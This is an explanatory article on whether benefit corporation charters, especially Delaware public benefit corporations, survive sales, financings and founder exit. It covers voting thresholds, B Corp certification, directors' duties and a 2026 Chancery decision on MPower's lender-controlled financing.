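# Do benefit corporation charters survive acquisition, fundraising and founder exit?

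## What a benefit corporation charter promises

A benefit corporation is a for-profit company whose legal form requires its directors to consider not only stockholders but also other people and a wider purpose, such as conserving the environment or improving health. It can pay dividends and sell shares like any other company. Maryland passed the first benefit corporation law in 2010. Today 42 states and the District of Columbia have one, according to the Grunin Center's *The State of Social Enterprise and the Law, 2025–2026* (2026), an annual survey from New York University's law school. OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, recently converted into Delaware's version, the public benefit corporation (PBC).

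The founders who choose this form usually believe in the purpose and control the company, so the legal commitment has little effect at first. It matters later, when the company raises large sums, lists its shares, finds a buyer, falls under its lenders' control or loses its founders. Whether the commitment survives those events depends a good deal on the governance rules that benefit corporations share with all other corporations.

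### Charter, board and stockholders

Founders create a company by filing a charter, formally a certificate of incorporation, with a state. The charter states the company's purpose, its classes of shares and the rights of each class. A PBC's charter also contains a public benefit clause, which states the company's specific public benefit. To amend a charter, the board normally approves new wording, the stockholders vote on it, and the company files the amendment with the state.

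The board of directors hires and supervises the chief executive and approves the largest decisions, such as issuing new shares or agreeing to a merger. Stockholders elect the directors and vote on a short list of major matters, including most charter amendments and most sales of the whole company, but they do not manage the business. Stockholders usually have votes in proportion to their shares, and an investor with more than half of the votes can generally choose the entire board. Investors in young companies often hold preferred stock, a class with extra rights that may include a veto over particular decisions.

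A founder who starts with all the votes gives up some of them with each large sale of shares. The charter's wording can stay the same while other people gain the power to change it and to choose the directors who apply it.

### Delaware's public benefit corporation

Most of the cases that matter here fall under Delaware law. Fyfe and Ensign Barstow (2021) write in *Board Playbook*, a guide for directors from the nonprofit B Lab, that later-stage companies with many investors use Delaware's statute more than any other. Nobody knows how many companies use it. The Grunin Center confirmed close to 7,000 benefit corporations from public records in 13 jurisdictions, more than 3,000 of them in Colorado, but could find no public list for Delaware, which it expects to be one of the main hubs. Any estimate of how often Delaware companies keep or drop benefit corporation status must therefore rely on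 a sample.

Section 362 of the Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* subchapter requires the charter to state in its heading that the company is a public benefit corporation (PBC) and to identify one or more specific public benefits. A public benefit is a positive effect, or a reduction of negative effects, on people, communities or interests other than the stockholders in their role as stockholders. The section's open-ended list of effects includes artistic, educational, environmental, medical and scientific ones.

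Founders can thus choose almost any wording. Fyfe and Ensign Barstow give two examples. The shoe company Allbirds named environmental conservation. Veeva Systems, a cloud software company, chose to make the industries it serves more productive and to create high-quality jobs. Almost any successful software company could probably claim to do what Veeva's clause describes. A clause that broad rules out so little that it can stay in force through almost any change of owner or strategy.

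Sections 362(a) and 365(a) contain the balancing requirement. Directors must manage the company in a manner that balances three things:

- the stockholders' pecuniary (that is, financial) interests;
- the best interests of those whom the company's conduct materially affects;
- the specific public benefit in the charter.

The statute does not rank the interests that directors must balance or set a minimum for any of them. A public benefit corporation whose charter names rural health as its purpose could probably still close a rural clinic that loses money, provided its directors had weighed the patients' interests and the charter's purpose against the cost of keeping the clinic open. A safe harbor protects directors who make such decisions on good information and without a conflict of interest, and only stockholders with a large enough holding can sue over how directors balanced the interests.

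Section 361 applies the rest of Delaware's corporation law to PBCs except where the subchapter adds or changes something. The subchapter adds no rule about who elects the board, so stockholders still elect a PBC's directors, even though those directors must weigh more interests than other directors do.

Incoming investors at least get notice that the company is a PBC. The company must say so conspicuously on any stock certificate, and must also say so in every notice of a stockholder meeting. If its name does not include "public benefit corporation" or an abbreviation, it must generally tell buyers that it is a PBC before it issues new shares to them, though public offerings and companies with registered securities are exempt.

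After that, accountability comes mainly from a statement the company must send its stockholders at least every two years on how it has promoted its public benefit and the interests of those it affects. The statement must include the board's objectives, the standards the board chose for measuring progress, factual information based on those standards, and an assessment of the company's success. By default, the company doesn't have to publish the statement or use a third-party standard, though its charter or bylaws can require more, such as annual or public statements. If a private PBC stops doing the work described in its public benefit clause, outsiders will often have to rely on evidence from its products, its former staff or the press.

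### The model in other states

Many other states followed a model that B Lab developed. Its main features are a purpose of creating a material positive impact on society and the environment, wider duties for directors, and a yearly report against an independent third-party standard, according to *How Benefit Corporations Are Redefining the Purpose of Business Corporations* (Clark and Babson, 2012). William Clark, who co-wrote the paper, is the lawyer who drafted all the early bills.

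The Illinois General Assembly's *Benefit Corporation Act* requires every benefit corporation to pursue "general public benefit", meaning a positive impact on society and the environment taken as a whole. A specific benefit is optional in Illinois, whereas Delaware requires one. Illinois directors must consider many interests, from suppliers' workforces to the global environment, including whether staying independent would serve the company best. They need not rank any of these above the others unless the charter requires it. An independent "benefit director" gives an opinion each year on whether the company kept to its purpose.

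Outsiders usually see more under this model because companies in most of these states must publish their reports, but each report is still the company's own account of itself. B Lab's *Benefit Corporations* describes performance under the legal form as self-reported and says B Lab has "no role in oversight". Fyfe and Ensign Barstow add that benefit corporations do not need an outside audit of their performance.

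### B Corp certification

People often call benefit corporations "B Corps", which confuses a legal form with a private certification. B Corp certification shows that a company has met standards written by B Lab. More than 10,700 companies in 104 countries were certified in May 2026, according to B Lab's *B Corp Turns 20* (2026). Many of them are not benefit corporations, since most countries have no such legal form, and benefit corporations do not have to be certified.

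The rules for B Corp certification have recently changed. B Lab's *Agreement for B Corp Certification Terms Summary* still sets out the older terms, under which B Lab certified a company for three years if it scored at least 80 points on B Lab's assessment. B Lab published a major rewrite of its standards in April 2025, and existing B Corps have been able to certify against it since February 2026. Companies must now reach minimum thresholds on each of seven topics, such as climate action and human rights. Outside firms approved by B Lab now conduct the audits, make the decisions and issue the certificates, while B Lab licenses the logo. According to B Lab's *Guidance for all B Corps due to recertify in 2026 and 2027*, a new certificate lasts five years, with a follow-up audit 12, 24 or 36 months after it takes effect.

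The standards require certified companies to adopt a legal framework that obliges them to consider all their stakeholders, meaning the people and interests their decisions affect. B Lab's *FR2*, the current guide to this requirement, specifies that the wording must be in the charter or an equivalent governing document, not in the bylaws. Fyfe and Ensign Barstow wrote in 2021 that a Delaware corporation can comply only by becoming a PBC.

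Most companies with less than $10 million in annual revenue and fewer than 50 full-time employees must change their documents before they certify. Larger companies get a grace period, which ends two years after certification in most places that have a benefit corporation law. A large company can display the B Corp logo before its directors have any new legal duties.

After a change of control, meaning a deal that lets a new person or group decide the stockholder votes, a certified company has 90 days to notify B Lab, and a new audit may follow. If the company drops the benefit corporation form and no longer meets the legal requirement, B Lab may revoke its certification. A company that loses its certification, or stops paying for it, keeps the same charter.

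### Legal survival and practical survival

A benefit corporation's commitment can therefore survive an event in three senses: the public benefit clause is still in force (legal survival), the company still holds its certificate, or the company still does the work that the clause describes (practical survival).

A benefit corporation's commitment can survive an acquisition in law only. Suppose a hypothetical Delaware PBC, Larkwell, makes cheap kits for testing well water. Its charter names safer drinking water in rural communities as its public benefit, and it is a certified B Corp. A maker of swimming-pool supplies buys all its shares. The new owner leaves the charter untouched, lets the certification lapse to save the fees, and within three years has switched the whole factory to pool-testing kits. Only stockholders can sue over the balancing requirement, and the pool company is now the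 only stockholder, so no one else can sue to enforce it.

Suppose instead that the buyer is a family firm that makes pumps for wells. It dislikes the extra paperwork, so it turns Larkwell into an ordinary corporation and deletes the clause. Then it doubles production of the rural kits, because they help to sell pumps. The work has grown without the legal commitment, but nothing obliges the family to continue it, and whoever buys Larkwell from them will have no duty to rural drinking water.

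Legal survival is easier to establish than practical survival, since anyone can order a copy of a charter from the state. Practical survival is a matter of degree. A company may keep the old product but charge more than the people it was meant for can afford, or keep the mission in only one small division. How much of this counts as failure depends on the wording of the clause. An outsider could judge it from Larkwell's clause but hardly from Veeva's, which is less specific.

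### B Lab's claim of protection

B Lab tells American companies that benefit corporation status "protects company missions through capital raises and leadership changes". In *Process & Requirements*, its US and Canadian branch puts the legal requirement under the heading "Mission Lock Your Company".

Other versions of the claim are narrower. B Lab's *The legal requirement for Certified B Corporations* says the framework ensures that a company "will continue to practice stakeholder governance" after such events. This concerns how directors make decisions, and it could be true of Larkwell under the pool company, at least on paper. B Lab's *Will I need to change my company's legal structure to certify?* says a company's values "can better survive new management, new investors, and even new ownership". This is the most modest version and the hardest to check, because it compares companies that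 have the form with similar companies that lack it.

The best argument for the claim is that leaders change, and only a company's legal structure can bind later ones. Joey Zwillinger, a co-founder of Allbirds, makes this argument in the opening letter of Fyfe and Ensign Barstow's guide. Zwillinger concedes that executives of ordinary Delaware companies already have wide latitude, so one might reasonably doubt that they need a special form to pursue a mission. The same guide quotes John Mackey, the founder of the grocery chain Whole Foods, on the activist investors who tried to force the company into a sale. Mackey wished that Whole Foods had been a benefit corporation at the time, and would have loved to test the form against them.

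Both are hopes about what the form would do under pressure. The structure of the statute counts against them, because it binds later directors to weigh the mission but lets later stockholders choose those directors and, with enough votes, rewrite the charter. If even one company drops its clause after a sale, "ensures" is wrong. One such case can't settle the comparative claim, and neither can a company that kept its mission, since the new owner may have continued the work only because it was profitable.

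## How the public benefit clause can be removed

Stockholders can remove a Delaware PBC's public benefit clause by amending the charter. They can also merge the company, sell its assets, reincorporate it in another state or dissolve it, so that the charter no longer governs the business. Since 2022 each of these routes has normally needed only approval by the board and by holders of a majority of all outstanding voting shares. The routes differ mainly in what an objecting stockholder can do.

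### Amending the charter

Section 242 of Delaware's General Corporation Law lets a company change its purposes in the same way as any other part of its charter. The board must adopt a resolution declaring the change advisable, and a majority of the outstanding voting stock must then vote for it. Once the company files an amendment ending its public benefit corporation status, it becomes an ordinary corporation.

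Removing the clause requires a charter amendment. Only directors can propose one, and they can refuse to, according to Open Casebook, an online law textbook. A board that believes in the mission can therefore keep the clause against a majority stockholder's wishes until that stockholder replaces the directors.

A class of stock gets its own vote on a charter amendment only if the amendment changes the class's par value or number of authorized shares, or harms powers, preferences or special rights particular to that class. Deleting a public benefit clause affects every share alike, so a special class held by the founders would probably get no separate vote unless the charter grants one.

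The vote doesn't need a meeting either. Section 228, reprinted in the Delaware General Assembly's *Chapter 256*, lets holders of enough shares approve an action by signing a written consent, without telling anyone else beforehand, unless the charter forbids it. The company must promptly notify the stockholders who didn't sign. In a private company with a few large investors, the smaller holders may not hear of the change until the clause is gone.

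A stockholder who objects can vote no, try to sell the shares, or join a suit over the balancing requirement if the plaintiffs together own enough stock. The stockholder has no right to appraisal, in which Delaware's Court of Chancery determines the fair value of the shares and the stockholder receives that sum in cash. Delaware's PBC law once granted appraisal to stockholders who objected to becoming a PBC, but never to those who objected to an amendment ending PBC status.

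### Merging into an ordinary company

A merger can remove the public benefit clause because the surviving company's charter governs the combined business. The PBC can merge into an ordinary corporation, or it can survive with a charter rewritten by the merger agreement. Under the Delaware Code, the board approves the agreement and holders of a majority of the outstanding voting stock adopt it. Investors who control the board and the votes could set up an empty corporation and merge the PBC into it.

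The version of section 262 in the Delaware General Assembly's 2020 act gives stockholders who object to a merger appraisal rights in most mergers, unless their stock is listed on a national exchange or has more than 2,000 holders of record. Those holders still have appraisal rights if the deal requires them to accept cash, or shares in an unlisted and closely held buyer. A listed PBC's stockholders can therefore seek appraisal if a buyer pays them in cash, but generally not if they receive the buyer's listed shares.

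Appraisal wouldn't help someone who bought the stock for the mission, because it pays them for their shares but leaves the merger in place.

Delaware allows a few kinds of merger without a stockholder vote, including one that places a company under a new holding company. The holding company must keep the public benefit clause, because its charter must match the old company's in nearly every respect. The Delaware Code's PBC subchapter still prohibits a PBC from merging with a nonprofit nonstock corporation, the usual form of a Delaware charity, but it prohibits no other mergers. A charity that wanted to take over a PBC's work would have to buy its shares or assets instead.

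### Selling the assets or dissolving the company

A company can also sell its business and keep its charter. Section 271 of the Delaware General Corporation Law lets the board sell all or substantially all of the company's assets if holders of a majority of the outstanding voting stock approve the sale at a meeting called with at least 20 days' notice. Stockholders who object have no statutory right to appraisal. The buyer gets the products, the brand and usually the staff, and runs the business under its own charter. The PBC keeps the proceeds and its public benefit clause, but the clause no longer covers the business it sold.

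The board does not need a stockholder vote to sell less than substantially all of the assets or to transfer assets to a wholly owned subsidiary. The section does not require that subsidiary to be a PBC.

A PBC that has pledged its patents and software to a lender can lose its whole business without a stockholder vote. Delaware's Supreme Court held in a case about Stream TV that even an insolvent and failing company needs that vote before it sells everything, according to Stradley Ronon's *Shareholder Approval Is Required Under Delaware Law*. But Section 272 now exempts two kinds of sale. A lender may use its ordinary legal rights as a creditor to sell assets that the company pledged as security for a loan. The board may also agree to a sale that cancels or reduces the debt, provided the assets are worth no more than the debt that the sale removes.

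To dissolve a company, a majority of the whole board must adopt a resolution, and the holders of a majority of the outstanding voting stock must approve it. If every voting stockholder consents in writing, the directors don't need to act, so a sole owner can dissolve a PBC alone. The company then has at least three years to settle its debts, sell its property and distribute what remains to the stockholders. These rules reserve none of the money for the public benefit. A stockholder who objects receives the same amount per share as other holders of that class, and can ask the Court of Chancery to appoint a receiver if there is good cause.

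### Moving to another state

A Delaware company can convert directly into a corporation of another state, whose law then governs it. Until 2022, this required the consent of every stockholder, though companies could avoid the rule by merging into a shell company in the new state. Now the board and a majority of the outstanding voting stock can approve a conversion, and stockholders who object have appraisal rights, with much the same exceptions as in a merger. Richards, Layton & Finger (2023), a Delaware law firm, described a similar change for moves abroad, from a unanimous vote to a majority.

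The same firm notes that a plan of conversion can specify the provisions of the new company's governing documents. Stockholders can therefore approve the move and the removal of the clause in a single vote. The new state may have stricter rules on giving up benefit corporation status, but those rules protect the clause only if the company becomes a benefit corporation there.

### How Delaware lowered its thresholds

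When Delaware created the PBC in 2013, it required a special vote for a corporation to become one or stop being one. The legislature relaxed these requirements in 2015 and repealed them in 2020.

| Period | Vote to become a PBC | Vote to stop being one | Special appraisal right |
|---|---|---|---|
| From August 2013 | 90% of each class, voting or not | Two-thirds of each class, voting or not | For those who objected to entering |
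| From August 2015 | Two-thirds of the outstanding voting stock | Two-thirds of the outstanding voting stock | The same, except for most listed or widely held stock |
| From July 2020 | Majority of the outstanding voting stock | Majority of the outstanding voting stock | None |

The original rules, in the Delaware General Assembly's *Chapter 122*, made it harder to become a PBC than to stop being one. That makes sense if the main worry was that investors who had bought shares in an ordinary company might end up in one with a different purpose.

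In 2015 Delaware kept the two-thirds threshold for leaving the public benefit corporation (PBC) form but changed whose votes count. The 2013 act had required two-thirds of every class of stock, including nonvoting shares, whereas the text of section 363 in Justia's *Certain amendments and mergers; votes required; appraisal rights* (2019) requires only two-thirds of the outstanding stock entitled to vote. Suppose a PBC had given its employees a class of nonvoting stock. In 2014 the holders of just over a third of that class could have kept the company in the form, however the investors voted. After August 2015 they had no vote on the matter. The legislature also changed the rules for becoming a PBC that year. Wilson Sonsini's *Converting to a Delaware Public Benefit Corporation* (2022), a law firm's guide, explains that the required vote fell from 90% to two-thirds, and the Harvard Law School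 Forum on Corporate Governance's *Amendments to the DGCL* (2015) records a new exception to appraisal rights for companies entering the form.

In 2020 the Delaware legislature removed the special vote requirements. The bill passed the House 40 to 1 and the Senate 21 to 0, and the governor signed it on July 16, according to Plural Policy's *HB 341* (2020). The general rule for charter amendments, section 242, now applies instead. *Public Benefit Corporations (DE)* (Klinger-Wilensky and DiVincenzo, 2020) confirms this for companies becoming public benefit corporations, and the same rule governs companies that give up that status. The latest amendments to Delaware's corporation law, summarized in LegiList's *HB 353* (2026), took effect in August 2026 and did not change these voting thresholds.

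The repeal of the two-thirds exit requirement took effect as soon as the bill became law and made no exception for existing PBCs. A company founded in 2014 expecting that leaving would require a two-thirds vote of every class could now leave by a simple majority, unless its own charter set a higher threshold. Founders who want a lasting threshold therefore can't rely on the statute.

Under the 2013 act, the old exit vote applied only to amendments and certain mergers, not to asset sales or dissolution. As worded, the act required the vote for a merger only if stockholders received shares or other equity in a company without the same public benefit provisions, so a buyer who paid entirely in cash could arguably avoid it.

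B Lab's model law is stricter than Delaware's current rule. It requires two-thirds of the votes of every class to end benefit corporation status, much as Delaware did in 2013. *The “Value” of a Public Benefit Corporation* (Fisch and Davidoff Solomon, 2021) reports that the American Bar Association, like Delaware, has made it easier for a company to leave the form under its own model corporation law.

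### What the thresholds mean in votes

Suppose Larkwell, the hypothetical maker of well-water test kits, has 10 million voting shares. Its founders hold 2 million in a separate class, and employees and investors hold the other 8 million.

| Rule for deleting the clause | Votes needed | Votes that can block it |
|---|---|---|
| Majority of all shares | 5,000,001 | 5,000,000 |
| Two-thirds of all shares | 6,666,667 | 3,333,334 |
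| Majority of all shares and of the founders' class | 5,000,001, including 1,000,001 founder shares | 5,000,000 of any kind, or 1,000,000 founder shares |
| Two-thirds of each class | 1,333,334 founder shares and 5,333,334 others | 666,667 founder shares, or 2,666,667 others |

These thresholds count all outstanding shares, so not voting has the same effect as voting no. If a company has 10 million outstanding shares and the holders of only 7 million vote, deleting the clause by a simple majority still takes 5,000,001 votes, or about 71% of those cast. This matters most in listed companies, where many small investors never vote.

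A two-thirds rule protects the clause less as a company sells new shares. Say the founders and loyal employees hold 3.5 million of Larkwell's 10 million shares, which is enough to block a two-thirds vote. If Larkwell sells 1 million new shares to investors, blocking takes 3,666,667 votes, more than the group holds. A separate vote for the founders' class would still protect the clause after that sale, because the new shares are not in the class. That protection would end if the founders left and sold their shares to someone who wanted the clause removed.

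A supermajority provision is a charter term that requires more than a simple majority for a given change. It doesn't protect the public benefit clause if a simple majority can repeal the provision itself. Suppose Larkwell's charter requires two-thirds of the votes to delete the clause but sets no threshold for changing that requirement. Investors with 5,000,001 of the 10,000,000 votes could repeal the two-thirds requirement and then delete the clause, without the 1,666,666 additional votes needed to reach two-thirds.

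If a charter requires a greater vote than Delaware law does, section 242(b)(4) of the Delaware Code by default lets stockholders alter or repeal that requirement only by the same greater vote. The rule doesn't protect voting requirements that appear only in the bylaws or in an agreement among investors.

The provision must also cover the other routes. If Larkwell's charter requires two-thirds only for an "amendment", the investors could use their 5,000,001 votes to merge the company into an empty corporation or sell its factory. Delaware courts tend to read special voting rights narrowly, so a careful founder would list mergers, conversions, asset sales and dissolution by name. Under section 272 of the Delaware Code, a charter provision on asset sales that first took effect in August 2023 or later still doesn't apply to the exempt sales of pledged assets unless it expressly says so.

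### The case against easy exit

Jill Fisch and Steven Davidoff Solomon, law professors at the University of Pennsylvania and Berkeley, argue that the PBC form is a weak way for a company to commit itself to a purpose. They compare stockholders' rights in PBCs and ordinary corporations and find that only stockholders, and not employees, customers or other people the company affects, elect the directors, approve mergers, amend the charter and decide whether to keep the form. The commitment therefore depends on stockholders' willingness to keep it. Fisch and Davidoff Solomon think it is most at risk when a protective ownership structure, such as founders' shares with extra votes, ends.

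They also object that most public benefit clauses are too vague to hold anyone to. They read the clauses of 14 Delaware PBCs: the four then listed on an exchange and the ten that had raised the most venture capital. They judged only one clause objectively measurable, that of the student lender MPower, whose stated benefit is lending to students from low-income backgrounds. Vital Farms, an egg producer, listed "bringing joy to our customers through products and services" among its public benefits, along with building a lasting and profitable business.

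Some of their evidence is weaker. They criticize the insurer Lemonade for aiming to be "the world's most loved insurance company", but they took that phrase from a news article. The charter wording in their appendix is more definite and commits Lemonade to insurance products in which charitable giving is a core feature. Their two case studies are the online marketplace Etsy, which dropped its B Corp certification after pressure from investors, and the ice cream maker Ben & Jerry's, which Unilever bought in 2000. These cases show that investors can push a company away from its mission, but neither company was a PBC at the time, so we can't tell from them whether a public benefit clause would have slowed the investors down.

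The professors also knew of no PBC that had used the easier exit, and they thought such conversions were unlikely in the political climate of 2021. Some companies have since given up benefit status, including Elon Musk's xAI, formerly a Nevada benefit corporation.

The main argument for allowing easy removal is that companies will more readily adopt a form they can leave. A board that might need to sell the company in five years, and the investors whose votes it needs, have less to fear from PBC status if a majority vote can end it. Fisch and Davidoff Solomon themselves expected the 2020 amendments to bring more listed companies into the form. They counted four listed PBCs in early 2021, and Wilson Sonsini counted 15 by January 2022.

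That growth is weak evidence that easier exit drew companies to the form. The 2020 act also lowered the vote needed to become a PBC and ended the special appraisal right, which could have forced a company to buy out objecting shareholders at a price set by a court. Wilson Sonsini credits part of the form's new popularity to lower barriers to *becoming* a PBC, and also mentions growing interest in social and environmental goals. Delaware could have made entry easier and kept the two-thirds vote to leave, but it changed both at once, so the count of new PBCs can't separate the two effects.

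Even if easy exit did attract companies, they may have been the ones least committed to staying. Fisch and Davidoff Solomon would prefer clauses with measurable goals and real limits on converting back. Founders can already write both into a charter, but they have to persuade their investors to accept them. Fisch and Davidoff Solomon's appendix reproduces the 14 companies' promises but not the votes required to change them, so it can't show how many founders had tried to add such limits.

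## What directors owe when control is sold, and who can sue

Stockholders can approve or reject a merger only if the board brings it to them. Directors usually choose the buyer and negotiate the terms, and in some deals they can transfer control without a stockholder vote. The duties directors owe in a sale can therefore matter as much to a company's mission as the voting thresholds.

### The Revlon duty

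Directors of an ordinary Delaware company have wide freedom in everyday business because, under the business judgment rule, courts won't second-guess a decision that disinterested directors made in good faith and without gross carelessness. Joo (2025), in *Can Entity Law Cure Corporate Social Irresponsibility?*, gives the example of Occidental Petroleum, whose board approved a $50 million museum for its chief executive's art collection and pledged another $35 million to run it. Delaware's courts let the decision stand because the company expected goodwill from it.

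Directors have less freedom when they sell control. The Revlon duty, named after a 1986 decision of Delaware's Supreme Court, requires directors of an ordinary company to get stockholders the best price reasonably available. Revlon's board had given its favored bidder an option to buy two divisions for at least $100 million less than they were worth. That ended the bidding, and the court struck the option down. Courts now review such sales under "enhanced scrutiny", meaning they examine whether the directors acted reasonably, because even honest directors may be tempted to favor one buyer for reasons of their own. A board under this duty can't choose a lower bid on the grounds that the bidder would treat employees better or keep a product's price low.

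The founders of the classified-ads site Craigslist also failed to justify a takeover defense by citing a mission. In 2010 the Court of Chancery struck down their plan to stop eBay, a minority stockholder, from buying more shares. They had argued that eBay would abandon the site's public-service mission and charge for more of its ads. The court found that they had adopted the plan to punish eBay for competing with them, and added that a corporation is not a suitable vehicle for "purely philanthropic ends".

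Joo thinks lawyers make too much of this remark, and that the founders got into trouble largely because they openly disclaimed interest in making money. On this view, benefit corporation laws are redundant, since ordinary directors can already pursue social goals if they don't admit to disregarding profit. The argument is persuasive for a donation or a pay rise, but less so for a sale of control, where courts apply a stricter test and can compare the price the board accepted with the price it refused.

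Directors selling a PBC therefore seemed to have conflicting duties to get the best price and to balance price against the company's public benefit and the interests of the people it affects. Leo Strine, then chief justice of Delaware's Supreme Court, argued in a 2014 article that the PBC statute had settled the matter and Revlon did not apply.

Alexander, Hamermesh and colleagues (2014) were less certain in *M&A Under Delaware's Public Benefit Corporation Statute*. They imagined a PBC called Praise Video, whose charter commits it to promoting Mennonite values. A publisher that may move the company into combat games bids $50 a share. A group that includes one of Praise Video's directors bids $41 and promises that he will run the business by Mennonite values for as long as he is chief executive. Neither bidder agrees to keep the public benefit clause. The other directors choose the $41 bid,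 which costs stockholders about $9 million.

Alexander and his co-authors doubted that a court could second-guess directors who gave up almost a fifth of the price for a deeply held religious view. But they thought a court might still test whether the board had obtained reasonable total value, counting both money and mission. The directors would then have to explain what they had gained by giving up $9 million, given that nobody was obliged to continue the mission for long after the sale.

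### How MPower's lenders gained control

*Del. Ruling Clarifies Public Benefit Corp. Fiduciary Duties* (Greco and Guarnera, 2026) reports that the Court of Chancery issued the first written decision on these duties on July 29, 2026. The decision, *Drakes Landing Associates, L.P. v. Tilden Park Capital Management, L.P.* (Cook, 2026), concerned a deal at MPower Financing, a PBC that lends to international students. MPower had issued more than $600 million in student loans with money from banks and other lenders, but it was short of cash and had no rival buyer. Fisch and Davidoff Solomon had judged its public benefit clause the only measurable one among the 14 they read.

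The facts come from the complaint, and nobody has tested them at trial. A court assumes a plaintiff's factual allegations are true when it decides whether to dismiss a case.

MPower's loan agreements required it to hold at least $17 million in cash by January 31, 2025. In October 2024 it had hired an investment bank to raise up to $100 million at more than $20 a share, but the effort failed. Two investment firms, Tilden Park and King Street, already held nearly $109 million of its debt and about 25.5% of its common stock. On January 20 they offered $15 million in new financing. On January 30, a day before the deadline, they raised the offer to $20 million and added a right to convert their debt into stock.

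The final conversion price was $2.25 a share, compared with $15.50 in MPower's last funding round, in July 2021. At the lower price, $109 million of debt converts into about 48 million shares instead of about 7 million. Full conversion would give the two firms about 85% of the stock and cut everyone else's stake from 74.5% to 15%.

The board provisionally accepted the proposal on January 31, without the votes of Tilden Park's two designees. It then appointed a special committee of three disinterested directors. One of them, Phillip Riese, had told the board that stockholders should approve any dilutive deal. MPower's lawyer and its chief executive also favored a stockholder vote, but one of Tilden Park's designees objected.

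The committee hired its own lawyers and a financial adviser, Gordian Capital, and told Gordian to look for a deal that would dilute the other stockholders much less. Potential investors had nine days in March to study MPower's records and submit terms. A group of existing stockholders offered to raise $20 million, on terms that the complaint doesn't describe, but Gordian turned them away.

Later that month, two groups that together held more than half of MPower's stock wrote to the board to object and ask for a vote, but the board never held one. The committee approved the deal on March 28, and the two firms agreed to lend about $28 million. They also gained the right to appoint seven directors (a majority of the board) and to veto new shares, new debt, mergers, changes to corporate documents and the hiring or firing of managers.

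The deal was not a merger, and a board generally doesn't need a stockholder vote to issue shares that the charter already authorizes. Morrison Foerster's *Delaware Court of Chancery Examines Fiduciary Duties of PBC Directors* (2026), a law firm's analysis, notes that the plaintiffs never alleged that MPower's governing documents required a vote.

The two firms will have the directors and the votes to delete the public benefit clause once they convert their debt. The agreement set December 31, 2025 as the latest conversion date, but Cook could not tell from the record whether the conversion had happened. Morris Nichols' *Chancery Dismisses Stockholder Challenge to PBC Change-of-Control Financing* (2026), an announcement by Tilden Park's lawyers, describes the conversion as complete.

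### What the court decided

Holders of nearly 30% of MPower's common stock sued the committee members for breaching their duties and the two firms for helping them. Cook dismissed both claims.

The judge first separated two meanings of Revlon. As a standard of conduct, it requires directors to get the best price. Cook concluded that PBC directors have no such duty because it would contradict the balancing requirement. As a standard of review, Revlon governs how closely a court examines what directors did, and this part may survive. A change of control has "enormous implications" for a PBC too, so a court might apply what Cook called "PBC" enhanced scrutiny and ask whether the directors' balancing fell outside the range of reasonableness. Cook did not decide whether that scrutiny applies because the safe harbor was enough to resolve the case.

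Under the safe harbor, section 365(b) of the Delaware Code, PBC directors satisfy their duties to the company and its stockholders if a balancing decision meets three conditions:

- the directors were informed;
- they were disinterested;
- the decision was "not such that no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve".

A plaintiff must plead facts suggesting that the directors failed at least one of these conditions. The MPower plaintiffs conceded that the committee members were disinterested, so only the other two conditions were at issue.

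The statute doesn't define "informed". Cook considered two tests. Under the business judgment rule, a plaintiff must show gross negligence, which in Delaware corporate law is close to recklessness. Under enhanced scrutiny, a plaintiff need only show that the directors' efforts to inform themselves fell outside the range of reasonableness. Cook didn't choose between them because the plaintiffs failed both. They admitted that they had no facts showing gross negligence. To meet the easier test, they had to plead that the directors had failed to inform themselves about the three interests they must balance, but the complaint covered only the stockholders' financial interest.

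Cook read the third condition as a test for corporate waste, under which the company would "literally have to get nothing whatsoever for what it gave". MPower had received money it urgently needed, and the plaintiffs had not alleged waste. On this reading, the third condition will rarely help a stockholder, since almost any real sale or financing brings in something.

The claim against the two firms failed because the committee had committed no breach for them to assist. Many companies' charters exempt directors from damages for carelessness, but such a clause doesn't protect outsiders who helped them breach their duties. The PBC safe harbor also protects outsiders, because it treats the directors as having committed no breach. Sidley's *Court of Chancery Confirms No Price-Maximization Duty on Public Benefit Corporation Directors* (2026), another law firm's analysis, advises companies to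 consider this broader protection when they structure deals.

The dismissal was with prejudice, so the plaintiffs can't file the same claims again. Sidley mentions no appeal in its September 2026 analysis. The Court of Chancery is a trial court, so Delaware's Supreme Court could still read the statute differently in a later case.

### Why the plaintiffs lost

The plaintiffs wrote their complaint as if MPower were an ordinary company. They objected to the dilution and faulted Gordian for not approaching possible investors such as the student lenders Sallie Mae and SoFi. They didn't allege that the committee had ignored the students MPower exists to serve. MPower's public benefit clause was unusually measurable, but it didn't help the plaintiffs because they never relied on it.

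The plaintiffs first argued in a later brief that the committee had done no balancing, because nothing in the record showed any. Cook rejected this argument because a plaintiff can't add allegations to a complaint through a brief, and because no facts supported it. Section 220 of Delaware's corporation law lets stockholders seek a company's books and records before they sue, but these plaintiffs hadn't done so. The committee's minutes might have shown whether anyone had discussed the students.

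A better-prepared plaintiff would still face obstacles. Read literally, Cook's test for "informed" requires a plaintiff to show that the directors failed to learn about any of the three interests. A board that studied the price carefully but never considered the beneficiaries might then pass the test, which would make little sense in a law meant to protect those beneficiaries. Cook did not need to settle the point because this complaint dealt only with price.

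Stockholders may also struggle to win damages. Under section 365(c), unless the charter provides otherwise, a failure to balance by a director without a conflict of interest does not count as disloyalty or bad faith in deciding whether the director can be exempted from damages or indemnified. If the charter also exempts directors from damages for carelessness, as MPower's does, stockholders will probably get no money from directors who simply forgot the mission. They can still ask for an injunction, but they need to act before the deal is done. MPower's stockholders sued more than four months after the committee approved the financing, failed to get an expedited hearing, and later dropped their request for an injunction.

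Founders can write a different rule on bad faith into the charter. That would strengthen the balancing requirement, though it might make directors harder to recruit.

### Refusing a richer buyer, or handing over control

The ruling helps a board that wants to reject a higher bid for the sake of the mission. Morrison Foerster reports that some lawyers call this power a "sweet pill", after the "poison pill" companies use against hostile takeovers. Under Cook's reasoning, Praise Video's directors could probably accept the $41 bid if they had no stake in it and had studied how each bid would affect the stockholders, the customers and the company's religious purpose.

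This freedom matters because a buyer who plans to end a costly mission can often pay more. Alexander and colleagues imagine a food-truck company that gives a sandwich to a hungry child for every one it sells. The donations reduce its profits and share value. A buyer that stops the donations keeps the savings, so it can outbid one that would continue them. An ordinary company's board would have to favor the higher bid.

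No court has yet tested the sweet pill, because MPower's directors did not reject a higher bid for the students' sake. The ruling also allows directors to refuse such a bid but does not require them to. An informed and disinterested board that took $50 from the maker of combat games would probably be just as safe. If most stockholders prefer $50 to $41, they can also vote down the $41 merger and later replace the directors.

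The safe harbor also protects directors who hand a company to its lenders even when holders of most of its stock object. MPower's directors did not have to show a court whether or how they had weighed the students' interests. If the new owners later drop the mission, the stockholders who opposed the deal will have too few votes to stop them.

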